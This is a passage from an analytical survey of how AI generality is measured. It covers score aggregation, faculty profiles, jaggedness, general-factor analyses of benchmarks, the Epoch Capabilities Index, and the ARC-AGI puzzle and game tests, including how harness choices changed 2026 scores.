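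Fourati offers one piece of outside evidence that his figures are more accurate than the arithmetic mean. His 24% for GPT-5 is fairly close to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a later edition of Chollet's puzzles, and his 7% for GPT-4 is close to the 6% it scored on a hard reasoning test. But percentages on different tests have no common unit, and an easier set of puzzles would have produced scores closer to the arithmetic mean.

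Instead of a mean, *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) takes a system's worst result within each family of abilities, and the system reaches a level only if every family passes a threshold. The best rule depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another in the work that matters. A system that forgets everything overnight can still be an excellent translator of short documents, and the arithmetic mean reflects that. But it would be a poor manager of a two-year building project however well it scored on everything else, so the lowest score is more informative for that job.

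### A profile in place of a single score

Burnell and colleagues keep the scores separate. They also list ten abilities, which they call faculties, but their ten differ from those of Hendrycks and colleagues. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting habits. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Mathematics, to which Hendrycks and colleagues give a tenth of the marks, is part of reasoning and problem solving here. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but they would still measure it.

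Evaluators first give the system a range of held-out tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, because a quirk of format can change a score for reasons unrelated to the faculty. An independent party should check the tasks. A representative sample of adults then does the same tasks, and the evaluators calculate the percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty and how uncertain that figure is. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) similarly recommends that forecasters use several measures with stated uncertainty rather than any single one.

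Burnell and colleagues conclude that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample across the whole range. Even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further checks, because no practical sample contains everything that people can do.

These percentiles are not comparable with those of Morris and colleagues. Most adults can't program, so a system that writes a passable script would beat most of a representative sample. Morris and colleagues would compare the same system with programmers, and it might then fall below the 50th percentile.

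The March 2026 paper contains no scores for real systems, only hypothetical profiles. Good tests exist for some areas, such as perception and world knowledge, but many are public, so AI systems may have been trained on them. To fill the largest gaps, Burnell and colleagues launched a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They planned to announce the winners on 1 June 2026.

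### Jaggedness

GPT-5's scores run from zero to full marks. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. A jagged system far outperforms people on some tasks but does worse than them on others that look no harder, including some that people find easy. The phrase "jagged intelligence" is usually credited to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Jaggedness differs from the unevenness that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measure, which concerns easy and hard tasks.

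In late 2025, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola asked the best models of the time to build a web page for practising three chess endgames in which White can checkmate in one move (*Cognitive Dark Matter*, 2026). The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces, which many novice programmers would struggle to do, but they usually set up impossible positions on it. A novice would at least have checked that the puzzles worked. Mineault and colleagues expect newer models to fix this failure, but they doubt that anyone can predict what the next one will be.

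This unpredictability is a problem for users. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes systems that are good on average but unreliable on some tasks, which users can't identify beforehand. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants considerably with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that seemed similar.

Jaggedness has proved harder to measure than to illustrate. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, put 155 open-ended scientific questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force, to 30 versions of 19 models. The strongest models were from the first half of 2025. For each question, a model proposed ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one, and its score was the number of ideas before that point. Models that did well on a similar test with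 everyday questions tended to do well here (a correlation of 0.76), but the ranking changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong in condensed matter physics and weaker in nanoscience, while a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics.

Mathur and colleagues also report that stronger models are more uneven, citing a wider gap between their best and worst questions, but a wider gap doesn't establish this. The score is a count with no upper limit, so a model that produced twice as many ideas on every question would have twice the gap but the same relative strengths and weaknesses. The study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether scientists would be more even. Its most useful result may be that teams of models outscored every individual model. This suggests that different models have different weaknesses, and that a system built from several models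 can be broader than any one of them.

Mineault and colleagues use another measure, based on how success falls as tasks get longer. They divide the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time by the length at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes people. If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, this ratio would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32. The ratio is close to that for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 onwards, and 0.04 for people.

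A low ratio means that success drops early and then levels off. A person who gets past the first difficulties of a long task will probably finish it, which Mineault and colleagues attribute partly to people noticing and fixing their own mistakes. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the length of task that models complete half the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio hardly changed. So newer models make fewer mistakes per step but still seem to recover from them less well than people do. Because the measure comes from coding tasks, it is only indirect evidence about how unevenly models perform across different kinds of tasks.

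Mineault and colleagues think jaggedness comes from gaps in the training data. People publish their essays and code but rarely write down how they noticed they were on the wrong track, so models can't easily learn this. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studies a different cause in a small artificial task. A network had to predict the next board in a series, which required computing certain sums from the current board and using a setting carried over from earlier ones. Learning to predict taught the network to compute the sums only unevenly, and this explained part of its failures. Nobody knows how much of the jaggedness of large models has this cause, because researchers seldom know which intermediate steps the models' tasks require.

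The choice of scale also explains part of the jaggedness in AI scores. A scale that gives a highly proficient adult full marks in every ability makes human scores even by definition. On a scale built around what computers do well, such as multiplying long numbers, human scores would be jagged instead.

### Whether human tests carry over to machines

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, argues that applying the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to language models is a category error. The theory describes humans, who hold about seven items in working memory, forget gradually and learn over years in a body. A language model does none of these things and processes its whole context in parallel. Reddy compares testing it this way to judging a river's athleticism by its speed. He also ran such tests on several models, but one of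 his scoring methods accepted only exact matches, so "The capital of France is Paris" would be marked wrong if the answer key had "Paris". Better scoring would fix that problem, so his case has to rest on his argument rather than on these results.

Both Morris and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues can reply that they test what a system accomplishes, whatever its mechanism. Someone who wants an assistant to remember tomorrow what it heard today has no reason to care whether the memory is in neurons, weights or a text file. Burnell and colleagues avoid dividing memory into "short-term" and "long-term", because those names refer to mechanisms in the brain, and propose to test only how well a system keeps track of information over time. This is a good answer to the comparison with the river, since it makes sense to measure a river's speed if one wants to know how fast it flows.

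Hendrycks and colleagues care about how a system gets its results. They describe some workarounds as "capability contortions", such as feeding a model a huge amount of text at every step to make up for its lack of long-term memory, or letting it search the web because it invents facts. They think these workarounds create an illusion of breadth. A model that kept good notes and reread them could therefore do well on memory under a scheme that scores only results, but still look deficient under theirs. Their practical reason is that long contexts are expensive and fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. Giving the system a task that lasts for weeks would test this directly. If it succeeded at an acceptable cost, the objection to contortions would be much weaker.

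The reply doesn't answer a more serious version of Reddy's objection. A mental test is short, and it is useful only because its result helps predict abilities it didn't measure. In people, working memory is related to reasoning and learning, so a few minutes of repeating digits backwards reveals something about both. But psychologists established such links by testing people, and we can't assume they hold in machines. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but had no ability to store new memories, which in a person would suggest brain damage. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers have yet to show how each faculty relates to a machine's performance in real work, and that AI systems will develop abilities that are not on their list. Researchers have begun applying factor analysis to benchmark results to find out how far one score predicts another in language models.

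## Whether benchmark scores reflect one general ability

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that a single general intelligence contributes to performance on all of them. Language models' benchmark scores are also correlated with each other, usually more strongly than people's test scores. This pattern is well established, but a single general ability is only one possible explanation for it.

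### How researchers look for a general factor

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. For every pair of columns, the researcher calculates a correlation. It is close to 1 if the models that do best on one benchmark also do best on the other, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component. If it accounts for 80% of the variance, one number per model is enough to reconstruct 80% of the variation in the table. The second component does the same job for whatever variation remains. (Factor analysis proper is a close relative that tries to count only the variation the benchmarks share.)

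If K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 60% of the variance across five benchmarks but 51% across forty. Studies with few benchmarks therefore tend to report higher shares even when their benchmarks are no more closely related. A small sample of models also raises the share, because some benchmarks' scores correlate by chance. To guard against this, researchers shuffle each benchmark's scores among the models many times and keep a component only if it explains more variance than the corresponding component in at least 95% of the shuffled tables.

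In human testing, the first component, known as g, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, according to studies David Krakauer cites in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Different sets of tests produce almost the same g, and g predicts how well people do at school and at work.

A general factor describes differences between models, so it can't show how broad any of them is. If every model in the table lacked long-term memory, as GPT-5 did, they would all score zero on a memory benchmark, and that benchmark would add nothing to the correlations. Pocket calculators' scores on addition, multiplication and division could have a very strong general factor, even though calculators can only do arithmetic.

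### How large the factor is in language models

The largest study, by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac in 2024, analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, as Krakauer reports. Ilić and Gignac preferred to say that this factor measures achievement, because the scores looked more like acquired knowledge than like reasoning about new problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

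Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got a lower figure in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, where the first component captures about half the variance in a wider and newer set of benchmarks. Many scores were missing, so Epoch AI estimated them from the scores of similar models. In a separate comparison of how benchmarks rank models, it found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as its rank on another mathematics test would.

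The pattern also holds across a much larger set of tests. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, 131 of which correlate positively with the first component. But two components predict missing scores better than one. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tests 83 models on six kinds of creative work, finds a single strong factor within creativity that remains after controlling for reasoning ability. A dominant factor in one set of tests therefore doesn't rule out another broad ability that those tests miss.

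### Whether the factor is shrinking

Krakauer reports the highest share for general benchmarks, 90%, from 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. He also argues that the factor has weakened since early 2024 as developers began to specialise. These are his figures for models released in each period, with the number of models in brackets:

| Period | Four benchmarks | Five benchmarks |
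|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3) | too few models |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8) | 92% (7) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7) | 77% (7) |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 64% (4) | too few models |

We can learn almost nothing from the fall to 64%. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on the four benchmarks, the first component's share reached 64% in one shuffled table out of 20. With four models, chance would produce that share more often, and he accepts that the figure can't be tested.

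He puts more weight on the fall from 92% to 77%, which he attributes to real divergence between models. But seven models per period is still very few, and the fall could also reflect a narrower range of ability. Average scores on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and the later period was half as long, so its models were probably closer together in ability. That would lower the correlations even if the models had not become more specialised, just as height predicts basketball skill well in the general population but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) also finds a single factor, which explains 79% of the variance among recent frontier models. It used different benchmarks, so the comparison is loose, but the factor has clearly not disappeared.

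Krakauer also examined what remained after removing the first component. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24. He concluded that models gain one skill partly at the expense of another, but most of this pattern follows from the arithmetic of removing the component. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable sets of scores that add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The positive correlations are more informative because they suggest two narrower groups of skills under the general factor, one linking competition mathematics with PhD-level science (0.59) and the other linking school arithmetic with coding (0.53).

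### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one number describes a model fairly well, it can also link models that have never taken the same test. This is useful because models outgrow benchmarks within a few years, so an early model and a recent one may have none in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a method for doing this, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method is similar to the one examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale:

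expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how quickly the score rises as capability increases. Suppose that two tests both have a slope of 0.1, and three models get these scores:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not taken |
| Model B | 88% | 12% |
| Model C | not taken | 27% |

If model A is at 130, its score of 50% on the easy test puts that test at 130 too. Model B's 88% on the easy test puts it 20 points above the test, at 150, because 1/(1 + e^(−2)) is 0.88. Model B's 12% on the hard test puts that test another 20 points up, at 170. Model C's 27% on the hard test puts it 10 points below the test, at 160. Model C is therefore 30 points ahead of model A, although they have no test in common.

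Epoch AI's software estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope at once. Its *Included benchmarks* page currently lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The slopes vary a good deal. In an example from its *Methodology*, the first ARC-AGI puzzles and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, are equally difficult. A model whose capability score rises from 140 to 150 should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

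Epoch AI fixes the scale of its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The original GPT-4 scores 126, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166. A system that excels in one field but does badly elsewhere gets a low score, so the index would not identify a narrow system that could be transformative.

The index can't show that models have a single ability, because its formula assumes they do. Researchers can still test how well the formula fits actual scores. Ho and colleagues found that it accounted for 71% of the variation, on average, for benchmarks with more than 25 results. Some of its errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

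### One deep ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which a single component would account for most of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own training, but the scores still rise together because customers want all of the abilities and developers train them all.

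AI systems have shown both narrow and more general abilities. AlphaGo's superhuman skill at Go did not help it with any other task, but early language models overtook specialised programs on many language tasks just by learning to predict ordinary web text. Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people for over a century. Spearman believed that a single general ability explained why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a general factor also appears if each test draws on many small abilities and the tests share some of them.

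The second component in Epoch AI's analysis provides some evidence about whether benchmark scores reflect one general ability. It has positive weights on benchmarks of agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights on video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". Anthropic, which makes Claude, had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

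In a purely deep world, only noise should remain after the first component. Epoch AI therefore takes the second component, Claudiness, as slight evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is slight because the component was barely larger than chance would produce. The five versions of Claude are also closer to one observation than to five, since Anthropic built them in succession with similar priorities. The second component's negative weights don't show that training models to act as agents makes them worse at mathematics. The first component's weights are all positive, and the second must be uncorrelated with it, so some of the second's weights have to be negative either way.

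A mixture explains the scores better than either extreme. Much of what improves a model carries over to other tasks, and targeted training adds strengths that carry over less. A purely contingent world, where abilities are entirely separate, doesn't fit easily because companies with different priorities should then produce scores with several large components, unless their priorities were nearly identical. The benchmark scores don't show how large each part of the mixture is. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries stronger evidence for the contingent world, but this training might carry over widely too.

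The answer matters for forecasts. In the contingent world, AI can still become very broad, but only while developers have the money and data to train each new ability. In the deep world, models would also improve at work nobody trained them for.

### Other reasons for scores to rise together

Newer models are better at almost everything, which is enough to make benchmark scores correlate. In a table that runs from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, nearly any two benchmarks will rank the models in a similar order. To remove this effect, Krakauer subtracted from each score the value predicted from the model's release date. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and every correlation stayed positive, so improvement over time explains only part of the general factor.

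Model size is harder to rule out as an explanation for the correlations. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in studies like Ilić and Gignac's mostly reflects how many weights a model has. When he included size in the statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining abilities predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method that relied on principal components. Size could still raise a single general ability, which would fit the deep reading, but it could also raise many separate abilities at once, and the correlations would look the same.

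Training data can also make scores on different benchmarks rise together, even if the models have no single general ability. Developers train on much of the same web text, which mixes chemistry, law and computer code. A model that absorbs more of it will improve in all three subjects, even if knowing chemistry doesn't help with law. Companies also train models to do well on the well-known benchmarks, whereas nobody trains a representative sample of people for an IQ test.

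The size of the factor also depends on which models and tests are included. *BenchScope* (2026) argues that a benchmark has no fixed number of dimensions, because the number changes with the models tested. Unusual tests can also change it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests from neuropsychology, and the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. But one part, in which the model completes a grid of shapes, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. With ten models, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only a hint that visual reasoning may be separate.

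### The missing unit

Even if one ability did lie behind the scores, nobody would know how to measure it in equal steps. A scale can have equal steps despite an arbitrary zero. In Celsius, for example, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30. Epoch AI's *FAQ* similarly claims that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 on the index is as impressive as going from 140 to 150.

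The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that these equal steps come from the formula, not the models. Suppose three models score 50%, 88% and 98% on the same test. With Epoch AI's curve, the two gaps in capability are almost equal. With the cumulative form of the bell curve, which has much the same S shape, the second gap is a quarter smaller than the first. Other curves can fit benchmark scores equally well, and they all keep the models in the same order.

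The essay says that a different curve would not much alter the overall picture, and that a more serious problem is that people design benchmarks around the models they want to compare. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to models that reason at length. Researchers were also releasing many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited those models. According to the essay, benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, so part of the acceleration could come from the change in tests. Epoch AI points out that the length of task models can complete, as measured by METR, also began growing faster in 2024. The essay responds that METR combined easier and harder sets of tasks, which could distort its trend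 in the same way, but says this is far from conclusive.

The same progress also looks different on the two measures. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of task length, so a steady rise on the index means exponential growth in task length. We can't determine from the scores whether general ability is growing linearly or exponentially. The scores do support the claim that Claude Fable 5 is better than GPT-5 across these tests. On the index, the gap between those two models is also about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but that comparison depends on the curve and benchmarks Epoch AI chose.

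## Tests on tasks the system has not seen before

A model can score well on a benchmark because it is capable or because it was trained on similar tasks. In the same way, a student who has worked through twenty years of past papers may pass the next exam but struggle with an unfamiliar type of question. To measure what a model can do beyond its training, researchers have to test it on tasks unlike any in that training.

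Keeping test items secret doesn't guarantee that they are new to the system. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the ARC Prize Foundation, explains how a model can be trained for a secret test if the items resemble published ones. The model generates similar tasks, solves them, checks the solutions with a program and trains on the reasoning that led to correct solutions. After millions of such tasks, hardly anything in the secret set is new to it.

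### The first two sets of puzzles

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, released the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. He later co-founded ARC Prize, which now maintains the series. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by removing everything except the largest shape, and the test taker has to apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search. Language models did badly until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3, one of the first to reason at length before answering, did far better.

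ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format, but its rules combine several steps, and people take about five minutes per puzzle. All the leading models failed at first, and ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* concluded that AGI still needed new ideas. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

ARC Prize suspects that practice explains part of this rise. When its staff tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred in its reasoning to the number 3 as green and the number 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses the same colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor its colours. This shows that the model recognised the format, which is unsurprising for puzzles that have been public since 2019, but not that it had practised on millions of similar ones.

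*Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the IT company Cognizant, reports that a tiny model trained only on ARC data solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Training the model and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one chip. The model can't hold a conversation or write code, so it is a narrow system with a high score on a test of generality. It solved only about 17% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

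### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The model is told that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not what the controls do or what counts as winning. In one game, the player has to work out that one key turns a container, that another pours paint, and that the aim is to copy a small picture in the corner. Each game has several levels, the first easy enough to serve as a tutorial. Later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

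The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys or flowers. They also checked that the games differed from one another, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for competitions. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so practice on the public games should help less.

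Early results showed that the models relied heavily on what they already knew. ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models kept mistaking new games for old ones such as Tetris and Breakout, then wasted moves following the wrong rules. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 discovered within six moves that one key turned the container and another poured, but it never combined the two facts.

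### Counting actions against people

ARC Prize paid nearly 500 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They had no training and one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level,

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

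Here a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline, the median number among the people who completed that level. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human baseline. An unfinished level scores zero, later levels count for more, and no game can score above 100%. Only actions in the game count, so thinking longer between moves does not lower a model's score.

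ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each game. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which only 145 (42%) succeeded. The baseline also excludes everyone who failed to complete the level, so if only four out of ten people complete a level, the median of those four is a strong player by the standards of the whole group. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

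momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", because the scoring rule guarantees high human scores and heavily punishes anything slower. The criticism of the headline comparison is fair. The models of March 2026 were far behind people, but the fair comparison on the public games is with something like 48%. momom2 also thinks the metric is close to a binary one, which seems half right. ARC Prize has since observed that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. A middling score therefore tends to mean that the model understood some games or levels and not others.

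### GPT-6 Astra

Scores on the private games rose from under 1% in March to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 2 September. ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses and at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs (to the nearest $100) for the 55 private games:

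| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,100) | 98.6% ($17,300) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,700) | 99.9% ($18,800) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,200) | 98.0% ($21,300) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,800) | 96.7% ($23,500) |

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it learned to finish the games.

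Astra's notes help explain its efficiency. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and what changes to make, in order. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and it wrote its own tools. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols.

People are still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each success.

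### What the harness changes

The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. It carries over the model's visible replies to the next move but not its hidden reasoning, so the model has to write down anything it will need later. This may explain why Astra did better in the standard harness with no hidden reasoning than with a little, since with none it presumably did more of its reasoning in the visible replies. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, keeps the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises the record when it gets too long.

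Before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the standard settings hid what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. Under those settings, the model had to work out the game again after every move, and it could no longer see its earliest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on the two settings it uses in its own products, one that retains reasoning and one that summarises long records. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

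ARC Prize insisted on a common interface so that it could compare different companies' models under the same conditions and keep out harnesses that contain their builders' own solutions. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize wrote a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. It also holds that a future AGI should be able to cope with the minimal interface.

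OpenAI's two settings were not designed for these games, so the worry about built-in solutions doesn't apply to them. Chollet accepted this in a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He distinguished custom-made harnesses from general settings available to every customer, and allowed the general settings as long as testers report settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

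The Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, because the human testers didn't lose their train of thought after every move. The standard harness is better for comparing models, though it also rewards skill at note-taking. These are the results for Astra and some later models, from ARC Prize's list and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
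|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize's list doesn't name the harness behind the 97.7%, but it appears to show each model's best score.)

The choice of harness reverses the order of the last two models. Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points in the standard harness and trails by 2 with the adapter.

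Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. But the headline understates the model's contribution. With retained reasoning and summaries, Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored at least 96.7% on the private ones with the same kind of help. Most of the difference between those two results must come from the model.

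The way a game is displayed also affects scores. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the public games in short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, beat every level of all five. ARC Prize had argued that seeing the grid was not the obstacle for models, since Opus 4.6 could solve a game in the same format with the Duke harness. The text versions suggest that visual and spatial reasoning was at least part of the problem, but the evidence is inconclusive. Some of the original logic is spatial and could not be copied exactly. A short string also takes up far less of a model's context than a grid of 4,096 cells, so the model could keep more of the game in its context.

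### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that beating the test would not prove that a system was AGI, and it repeated this after Astra beat it. The test's games are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the rules and the goal never change. Someone running a restaurant, by contrast, has to deal with suppliers who break promises and customers whose tastes change, and may wait months to find out whether a new menu was a good idea. The games are also short, with a median human attempt of 7.4 minutes, so the test can't show whether a system would keep learning over weeks.

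Counting actions also captures only part of Chollet's definition, under which a system earns less credit for a skill if it starts with more of the solution. The count measures how much experience a player needs within the game, but not how much the player knew beforehand. Astra started with what it had learned from an enormous amount of text and code. Its training may even have included games made to resemble these, the kind of preparation ARC Prize most wants to discount. Such preparation would help less on the private games because they differ from the public ones, but outsiders can't rule it out without seeing the training data.

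Results on other tests are a further reason for caution. Astra's very large gain at learning unfamiliar games did not raise its score on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates from many benchmarks. TNW reports that Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced. Success on one kind of new task also doesn't guarantee success on another. In October, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

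A purpose-built system can do well too. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.6%, using a system that runs offline. Its earlier entry, which won a prize in June, used a small open model that played by writing and running code. The competition uses a different set of private games, so its scores are not directly comparable with those in the tables.

### Moving goalposts or a shrinking gap

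Each time AI has caught up with one version of the test, ARC Prize has produced a harder one. ARC Prize says it is measuring the gap between current AI and a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A test that no longer shows this gap can't measure it, so ARC Prize has to change the tests even if its definition of general AI stays the same.

ARC Prize's earlier statements mostly support this defence. In spring 2026, when the best models scored under 1%, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize later described Astra's result as meaningful progress, and its co-founder Mike Knoop said that the evidence to call it AGI was lacking. Neither statement contradicts Chollet's earlier claim.

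The time models take to master each version also seems to be shrinking. The first set of puzzles lasted about five years, the second little more than one, and ARC-AGI-3 just over five months. In July, Alberto discussed Sol's 7.8% score in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and, extending the trend, guessed that models would saturate the test by the end of the year. They did so in less than two months. Some of this acceleration must come from the attention the series now gets. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that four leading companies published ARC-AGI scores for their models in 2025. These companies have more money and more reason to do well on the tests than anyone had in 2019.

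Meanwhile, the tasks designers need to defeat AI have become harder for people. The typical time a person takes to solve one rose from 30 seconds to about five minutes and then to eight. If models still lacked something basic about learning, one might expect designers to keep finding 30-second puzzles that models can't solve.

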